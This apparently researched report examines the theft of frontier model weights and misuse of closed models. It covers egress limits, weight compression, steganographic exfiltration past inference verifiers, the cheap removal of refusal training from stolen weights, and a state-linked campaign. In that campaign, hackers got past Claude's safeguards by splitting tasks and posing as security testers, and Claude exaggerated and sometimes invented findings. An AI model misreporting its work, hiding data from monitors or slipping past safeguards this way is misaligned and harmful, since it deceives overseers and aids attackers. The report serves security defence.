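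Nevo replies that the country should develop the tools now, which wouldn't in itself slow AI progress, and decide later whether to use them. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* adds that waiting until security becomes critical would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to use whatever the company could put together quickly.

This is a good argument for preparing early, but preparing doesn't protect anything until the company activates SL5. A state could steal the weights before the company decides it needs SL5, or during the six months that activation takes. The company would also have to end or severely restrict outside access to its best model while competitors kept selling theirs. A government requirement on all of them would remove much of that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

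### Who has started, and by when

No leading developer appears to have announced a date for reaching SL5. Anthropic's isolated environments and the Task Force's gateways are still prototypes of parts of an SL5 system. The December reviews that Faisal describes put Anthropic and OpenAI far below SL5. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

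The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late for the models it most wants to protect. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate its own research before anyone reaches SL5. A company that expected this in mid-2028 would have to decide by the end of 2027 to switch SL5 on, with the buildings, chips and vetted staff already in place.

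## Experiments on slowing and detecting the copying of weights

An SL5 data centre may be years away, but developers can already use the size of a model's weights to slow their theft. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the data centre, can leave enough room for customers' answers, at a few kilobytes a page, while making it slow to copy terabytes of weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that such a limit could work even if attackers completely control the servers, as long as they can't change the limit itself.

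Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, thought there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that serious work on the limits would at least add a useful line of defence.

### How long a copy takes

The copying time depends on the size of the files, how far the thief can shrink them, and how much the thief can send each day:

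days to copy = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) ÷ (compression ratio × bytes leaving per day)

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights (parameters), each 16 bits or 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If outgoing data is limited to 10 gigabytes a day and a thief uses the whole limit, copying the weights takes 200 days, or 20 days if the thief first compresses the files to a tenth of their size.

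A thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would soon notice. A thief who used only a tenth of it would again need 200 days to extract the compressed copy.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain why it matters how long a theft of weights takes. A very fast theft is over before anyone can react. If it takes days or weeks, the security team has a chance to find and stop it. If it takes years, the model may be out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

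### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Engineers who compress a model for ordinary use want it to run well immediately, so they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size. A thief can compress the weights much more, send them out, and repair the damage later with further training.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measured how much compression lowers a model's quality. The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, retrained them briefly, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column below applies each compression ratio to the invented 2-terabyte model.

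| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score | Days to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% | 200 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5% | 25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9% | 14 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4% | 7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% | 200 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5% | 38 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2% | 28 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11× | 48.5% | 19 |

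Retraining the smaller model took only a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, so nearly all the recovered ability came from the compressed weights.

The paper describes the 14-fold result as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance. This overstates the result, because the model also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the exam doesn't measure. The larger model lost five points at only fivefold compression, but it received a twentieth of the retraining, and a state could do far more. At the two milder settings, an existing compression method scored about as well on the larger model. The new method was clearly better only at the strongest setting, where it scored 48.5% against the existing method's 34.0%.

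Frontier models may be easier to compress than these small ones. When the researchers reduced Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, the restored weights stayed very close to the originals. That 160-fold compression would let an attacker copy the invented model in 30 hours. But the researchers only compared the weights and didn't test whether the restored model could still do anything useful. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the work, claimed up to 16-fold compression, and the 2026 paper extends the range to 100-fold. The exam results don't support the higher figure, but a developer choosing an egress limit should still allow for it, because a limit that is too loose could let an attacker copy the whole model.

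### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

The 2026 paper also estimates how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, the size it assumes for GPT-4. In its scenario, the attackers control a server that answers customers, but the developer inspects everything that leaves it. The attackers therefore have to hide the weights in normal-looking answers to accounts they control, a technique called steganography.

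The estimate assumes that the attackers control up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users. It also assumes that they can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data and that they compress the weights 32-fold.

If each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the weights takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. Adding half an hour of speech a day shortens the theft to six days without compression and less than five hours with it.

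Adding images therefore speeds up the theft more than compressing the weights does. As a fairly simple remedy, the paper suggests putting the image and speech generators on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the main model's weights.

The estimate also includes a chance *p* that the developer discovers the theft on any given day. If the theft takes *T* days, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 0.1%, compression raises the chance of success in the text-only case from about 0.2% to 83%.

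These figures probably favour the attackers. The value of *p* is a guess and stays the same however much the attackers send, although 200,000 fake accounts would be hard to hide. The attackers also have to compress the weights on the developer's machines, where staff might notice the extra work. And 32-fold compression is slightly stronger than any the researchers tested on an exam.

### Changing the weights to protect them

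The researchers tried three defences that alter the weights themselves. The first, extra training, made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to a two-week theft.

The second defence changes the weights regularly without changing what the model does. Part of a language model depends only on the product of two tables of numbers, so a developer can alter both tables while keeping their product the same, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. Pieces that a thief copied on different days would then not fit together. But the thief can use the unchanged product to convert the pieces to a common form. The researchers quickly recovered a working version of one layer this way. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

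The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read the whole label after further training. They concluded it was the most attractive of the three because it takes little compute and works.

A watermark helps investigators find the source of a leak, but it doesn't slow the theft. Investigators can read it only if they get hold of the stolen weights, and a state that keeps its copy secret won't let them. The researchers also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and heavy compression might damage it.

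### Making customers' answers smaller

A developer can't set the egress limit below what its customers need, but it can compress the answers it sends them. Greenblatt proposed putting a copy of a weak model, whose theft wouldn't matter much, on each side of the limit. The weak model can predict much of what the strong model writes, so the protected servers send only the information needed to correct its predictions, and the copy outside reconstructs the full answer.

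The benefit depends heavily on how well the model's output can be compressed. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model whose weights fill 100 terabytes and which writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. The books would fill 10 terabytes if compressed to 0.1 bits per token, but at 1 bit per token they would take up as much space as the weights. In a small experiment, text was compressed to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

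In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on real chatbot conversations. A small open-weight model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, or 9% with add-ons trained for topics such as computer code and fiction. At 9%, the hypothetical developer could cut its daily limit from 10 gigabytes to 0.9. A thief who compressed the weights 14-fold would then need about 160 days to steal them, instead of 14.

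They also tried a method based on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answers. Haiku then revises its draft. The protected servers can run their own copy of Haiku to work out what it will ask, so they need to send only ten bits, one for each answer.

Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Haiku corrected its answers to 23–72% on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones. But it often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On programming problems, it corrected 36% that way and 38% when Opus answered them. Opus also had the correct solutions to refer to during the test, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. The method is therefore far from ready to replace ordinary answers, whereas the method behind the 9% result leaves the text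 unchanged. Both methods need the two copies of the small model to behave identically, which is hard to guarantee on real servers.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An egress limit can't distinguish a legitimate answer from one that contains a piece of the weights. In a 2025 study, Rinberg and colleagues tell the two apart using the way language models choose their words.

To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using random numbers. These come from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the same model, request and seed can repeat the choice. A hacked server that hides data in an answer has to choose some tokens differently.

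In the proposed system, a gateway records each request, answer and seed. A separate verification server randomly samples these records, recalculates the token probabilities and checks whether the seed produces the recorded tokens. Because the server can process a whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, it uses the hardware perhaps three to five times as efficiently.

The verifier can't insist on an exact match, because tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change an honest choice. It therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding produced each unexpected token, and accepts the plausible ones. This leaves a thief a little room. If the verifier would accept two tokens at some point in the answer, the thief can hide one bit by choosing between them, and four acceptable tokens allow two bits. If only one is acceptable, the thief can't hide anything there.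 For tokens that pass the check, the limit for a whole answer is

hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

This holds however clever the thief's code is. Tokens that fail the check can carry more, but they also raise suspicion.

The team tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks would limit a thief to less than 0.5% of the data that could be sent from an unchecked server. A 500-token answer could hide about 40 bits instead of more than 8,000. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold, so the 14-day theft of the hypothetical model would take nearly eight years. The gain would be smaller if the thief was already using only part of each answer to avoid notice.

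These figures are upper limits calculated from honest traffic. The team didn't test the verifier against a simulated thief, so there is no measured detection rate. It did calculate that if 1% of messages contain hidden data, the verifier needs to check 460 random messages for a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 for the same chance of including at least 100.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's list of results puts it at 0.01% of honest tokens, but the abstract gives 10⁻², which would be 1%. If errors are independent, about one in twenty 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate. Either way, a security team would have to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone, and the researchers leave each company to decide how.

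Busy commercial services may also give thieves more room than the test did. When the team sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the team's own machines. The team leaves open whether attackers could find prompts that produce unusually many splits.

The guarantee holds only if attackers cannot alter the records, predict which ones the verifier will check, or choose the seeds. If they could choose the seeds, they could send hidden data by picking among normal answers. A state that has taken over the main servers may well try to take over the verifier too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the verifier separate hardware and staff and almost no network connection. This isolation is more practical for the verifier than for the main servers, because the verifier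 can work slowly and needs to send out little more than its verdicts.

### What these defences leave out

All of these designs protect the network connection of servers that answer customers. They don't stop the thefts on RAND's list that bypass this connection, such as physically removing a drive. Rinberg and colleagues describe how a developer with valid credentials could copy a whole checkpoint from a development machine to outside cloud storage. A thief might also take an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then need only the key, which is typically 32 bytes, far too small for an egress limit to stop.

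The verification study also assumes no side channels. But a hacked server could leak information by slightly delaying some answers, even if every word was correct. Sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths would help, but customers might have to wait longer.

Attackers who control the servers could also leave the weights where they are and run the model there without monitoring. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less bad than a full theft, and hard to keep up for long without being detected. These defences also do not stop a rival from training its own model on the answers that ordinary accounts receive, since those answers are genuine.

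In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough that thieves would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected, even if they had broken into much of its network. This suggests the limits weren't yet that low. The company also said that setting limits had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

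Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of the limit, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long copying the weights would take. The company's ASL-3 report lists the controls among its protections against non-state attackers, but a low enough limit would also slow a state.

Anthropic's Keri Warr co-wrote both the verification study and the work on compressing answers. The verification study credits Jacob Lagerros with insights from using the scheme "in real-world settings", but doesn't identify which company's models were involved.

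## What remains of misuse safeguards after weights are stolen

If the egress limits fail and an attacker steals Claude Fable 5, they have something close to Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations. Anthropic calls the two "the same underlying model" but doesn't say that the weight files are identical. Any difference is probably minor, because Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier redirects a request.

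Anthropic's server-side safeguards would do almost nothing against the thief:

| Safeguard | What it does on Anthropic's servers | What it does to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Nothing, because a private copy needs no account |
| Classifiers | Send requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 | Nothing, because the thief won't run them |
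| Monitoring | Keeps 30 days of traffic so that staff can find attacks spread over many requests | Nothing, because the traffic never reaches Anthropic |
| Bans | Shut out customers who misuse the model | Nothing, because there is no account to close |
| Staged release | Gives defenders the restricted abilities first | Takes away the defenders' head start |
| Rollback | Lets Anthropic withdraw a model | Nothing, because the copy keeps running |

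Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief test. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those classifiers, so they don't need a jailbreak to get past them.

Anthropic has already used rollback on these models, suspending access to both after the launch and later restoring it. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, cites Fable 5 as an example of the control governments have over closed models because a closed model runs in one place under one operator. Anyone with a stolen copy could have kept using it throughout the suspension.

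The thief would also face fewer restrictions than any one group of approved customers. Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for security organisations. For a small number of biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A stolen copy would have neither set. Limiting Mythos 5 to a few customers also doesn't reduce the number of servers a thief could target, because every server that runs Fable 5 for the public holds a model with the same abilities.

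### Refusal training

Refusal training is part of the weights, so a stolen copy includes it. Ordinary tests don't show how well it would work without other safeguards. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on cyber tasks, and five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw. Of the three open-weight models, one never refused and the others refused five and ten times. But the closed models were tested through their developers' services, where a refusal can come from the model or from a classifier, and only the model's own refusals would remain after a theft.

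Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

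Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline.

The team then tried to improve the model's dangerous skills. Its biology scores rose, but it still trailed OpenAI's closed o3 model on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3. Its hacking hardly improved, and it couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI had also rated o3 below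 that level.

OpenAI could release gpt-oss because the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, even with its refusals removed, so the decision didn't depend on refusal training. Anthropic and OpenAI can't make that argument for Fable 5 or Astra, which have strict safeguards because their abilities are dangerous.

Removing only a model's refusals can cost far less than Wallace and colleagues' budget. *Guardrails Under Test* cites researchers who cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200. Others have removed refusals from a model with a trillion weights. In Tech Against Terrorism's own tests, two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Removing refusals can make a model somewhat worse at other things, which may matter to a thief who wants its full abilities.

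Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some train the model against simulated attacks, and others try to ensure that harmful retraining also ruins its general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen such defences and tested six on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The attack was simply to continue the harmful training for three passes through the data.

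In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. At the highest learning rate, the defended versions of one of the four models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended version. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the attacked model's general abilities.

A developer must choose its defence before the theft, but the thief can study the stolen weights and then decide how long to train them. A defence that no one has broken in published tests may therefore still fail against a patient thief.

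### Filtered training data and unlearning

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering lasts longer as a safeguard because a model can't easily output information it never learned.

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help with weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

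The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, but the same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

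Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. It may add more if it can combine hundreds of passages that a novice wouldn't understand.

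Ten thousand steps are cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time for someone who has suitable data and knows how to use it. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same run on a model with a trillion weights would cost about $7,000.

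Maiwald and colleagues did a similar experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained versions with up to 3 billion weights on data that left out viral proteins, then restored the models' ability to predict viral sequences. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but it was still trivial for a criminal group, let alone a state. Most attackers would find it harder to get the missing data, though a government with its own virus laboratories may have plenty.

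More recent work combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. During training they also repeatedly pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed texts. They then counted how many tokens of medical text would bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting such text:

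| Protection, on models with about a billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Unlearning therefore added very little. Suppression during training made the attack 20 times longer, compared with only three times on the smallest model, so it might work better still on large ones. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in training. (The figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested the models with exam questions.)

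Milder filtering may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats classifiers as an additional protection for developers who keep their models behind an API. These developers could also use filtering to make their weights less valuable to a thief. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dangerous knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. A thief would then need to steal both the weights and the database to get that knowledge.

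Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines the knowledge to a small group of weights and removes them from the public version. Only a few well-guarded servers would then need to hold the full version, whereas every server that runs Fable 5 holds Mythos 5's abilities. These ideas are more promising for biology than for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that customers pay for.

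### What it takes to run a stolen model

The thief needs enough chips to hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 chips. Four servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for the calculations. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this costs about $3,000 a day. If the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, one server is enough and the cost falls to about $770 a day. A setup like this could support a team of hackers, but not millions of customers.

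Attackers also need software that runs the model correctly. Such software is free for open-weight models, but a closed developer's code is private and its model may have an unusual design. Attackers who break into a server that handles customer requests would find the code alongside the weights, but those who took only a backup of the weights might need skilled engineers to work out how the model's parts fit together.

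A state can supply all of this. It can run the model in its own data centres, where no cloud company sees what it is doing, and assign engineers to adapt it. A computing budget in the low millions of dollars, like the one Wallace and colleagues assumed, is more than a lone hacker could afford but well within the $10 million limit RAND gives for an OC4 operation.

A criminal group would struggle to do the same work but might not have to. If it gets the weights from a state or downloads them after a leak, someone else may already have written the software and removed the refusals. The group would then need only servers. Renting them would leave payment records and expose the group to the cloud company's identity checks, a disadvantage a state doesn't have.

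A group that wants to misuse a stolen model may not need its own servers. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too big for home hardware, but somebody could offer it as a paid service from a country with permissive laws. Users would need only an account. They would still reach the model through an API, but the people running the service would have no reason to refuse anyone.

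### Thefts and leaks so far

Nobody is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025, and the security reviews reported in December 2026 still discussed theft as a possibility. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, since a company might not notice one and might not have to report it.

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA models, which the company offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating and people soon built modified versions. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

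The LLaMA leak shows how little a developer can do once copies of a model's weights are public. It is a poor guide to the harm a leak could do today, because the models of early 2023 were much less capable. The LLaMA leak also didn't require a state's resources, since Meta had already sent the files to many people outside the company.

### What a developer can do after a theft

If the developer notices the theft in progress, staff can disconnect the servers, which may leave the thief with too little of the model to be useful. If the thief has a complete but encrypted copy, the developer can still prevent its use by protecting the key. Once the thief has a complete, unencrypted copy, the developer has no control over it and probably can't see what the thief does with it.

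The company can still tell other people about the theft. The European code of practice requires a report to the regulator, but warning possible victims would do more to reduce the harm. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing threat and incident information as the second most important priority in AI security, and incident-response playbooks as the third most cost-effective. A playbook would settle in advance whom the company calls and who may approve a public statement. Without one, the company might spend the first week arguing about these decisions, especially if its share price is at stake or an intelligence agency wants to watch the thief in secret.

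A useful warning would describe what the model does well. If it is especially good at exploiting flaws in web browsers, browser makers can search for those flaws first, and hospitals and power companies can install the fixes sooner. The developer could also give many more defenders access to its own copy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already does this on a small scale with Mythos 5. Strengthening defenses against biological threats takes longer because it requires better disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment.

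Withdrawing the model from the API would often be a mistake, because defenders would lose access while the thief's copy kept running. Whether to keep the API's classifiers depends on how widely the copy has spread. If one state has it and keeps it secret, the classifiers still block misuse by everyone else. If anyone can download it, the classifiers mainly inconvenience honest customers, and the developer could reasonably relax them for people who fix software.

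The developer also has to redo its risk assessment as though it had published the weights. For Larkspur, the invented company whose expected annual harm was 10 + 90*p* million dollars, *p* becomes 1 and the expected harm rises to $100 million, five times the company's limit. Better classifiers can't reduce this figure. If hospitals and manufacturers closed half the gaps the criminals rely on, and harm fell in proportion, the expected harm would drop to $50 million.

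A real developer could replace Larkspur's guesses with tests like those on gpt-oss, where the developer's own staff remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do. Running them before any theft would be better, partly because the results would show which defenders to warn. They would also help the company decide whether to pause its next model, as the NIST draft advises when the risk of theft grows.

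*Guardrails Under Test* recommends extending safety obligations along the supply chain to the firms that host models. Such rules might stop a criminal group from renting servers to run a stolen model, but they would not stop a state from running it on its own servers.

### Whether open-weight models make theft matter less

A theft matters less if anyone can soon download a model that is just as good. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These models also refuse very little. One of them, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On this view, a theft only gives attackers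 a few months earlier the capabilities they would have gained anyway.

Many criminals might not want the stolen copy. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but it may be good enough for a gang that mostly breaks into badly protected companies.

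But a few months can make a large difference in ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British-American assessment, tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards, so those models' results are close to what a thief would get.

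The simulated network had no defenders, and real attacks are harder. Still, anyone who stole one of those American models in July would have gained abilities that no free model offered. AISI's 4-to-7-month estimate doesn't contradict this, because it compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. It doesn't cover biology or show how long open models would need to match the large jump that closed models made in April.

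How long a thief stays ahead also depends on when the theft happens:

months of advantage = months by which open models trail + months between the theft and the model's release

The later a thief takes a model, the shorter their lead over open models. If open models trail by six months, a thief who takes a checkpoint three months before release has a nine-month lead, and one who takes it three months after release has a three-month lead. If the developer releases a new model every four months, thieves who can stay inside its network and copy each one will always be ahead of open models.

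Some of the harm may also outlast the thief's advantage. Hackers who use a stolen model to enter a power company's network in March may still have access in September, after everyone has a similar model. AISI treats the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft cuts that time short. The thief may also help open models catch up sooner by publishing the weights or training an open model on the stolen model's answers.

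Comparing each model only with the best free one can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release making a clear difference. If ten successive models are each 5% more capable than the one before, the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. A developer that looks only at marginal risk could decide every time that a theft would change little, even after both its own model and the free one have become dangerous.

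## State-linked hackers who used Claude through accounts

A state can use a closed model for hacking without stealing it. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude accounts to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for attackers who abuse AI.

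### How the campaign worked

The hackers ran many accounts and hid their location by sending traffic through a network they controlled. They split each attack into small tasks so no single task looked malicious. They also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. This was plausible because honest security testers make many of the same requests as attackers.

The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands as well as write them. A person chose each target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. It stopped for human approval at the most important points, such as before attacking a system or taking data out. Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

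Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If each four-hour job needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise 24 such jobs at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that Claude, under one operator, had done the work of a ten-person team.

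The real gain may have been smaller. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The 80–90% figure also covers only the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people did the hardest part, which was building the software that gave Claude its tasks.

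### Two weeks to notice and ten days to respond

One of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have kept working for up to 24 days after that first attack.

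At the hearing, a congressman asked why detection had taken so long. Graham blamed the hidden network, the splitting of tasks and the cover story. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considers two weeks fast for a case this difficult, but points out that the attackers could keep trying to break into their 30 targets during that time.

Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a company's network, so the warning mattered more to the breached organisations than the ban.

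### Doubts about Anthropic's account

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called Anthropic's report "made up". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it described off-the-shelf techniques and gave no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file names that other organisations can look for. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, defenders can't tell whether the same group attacked them too.

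Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners, but it doesn't help small companies without an agreement or let independent researchers check Anthropic's claims.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. Klein concedes that it was not fully automatic. Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publishing it, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

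These objections weaken the claims about autonomy more than the basic claim that hackers misused Claude. Anthropic might want to show off what its model can do, but it had less reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. The link to the Chinese state is harder to judge from outside because some of the evidence remains private. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists the group only as likely linked to China, a weaker claim than Anthropic's.

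### Later cases from Russia, China and Iran

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls the extra harm attackers can do with AI "uplift", and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. For the three operations below, it describes the uplift but does not quantify it, and gives no start or end dates.

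The clearest espionage case is GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. They took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. They also spent several days working out how a drone's vision system was built.

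Anthropic thinks AI mainly made this group faster. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. In the past, writing a new detection rule took defenders a little work and forced attackers to develop new tools. Anthropic says capable attackers may now, at least in theory, be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can write rules.

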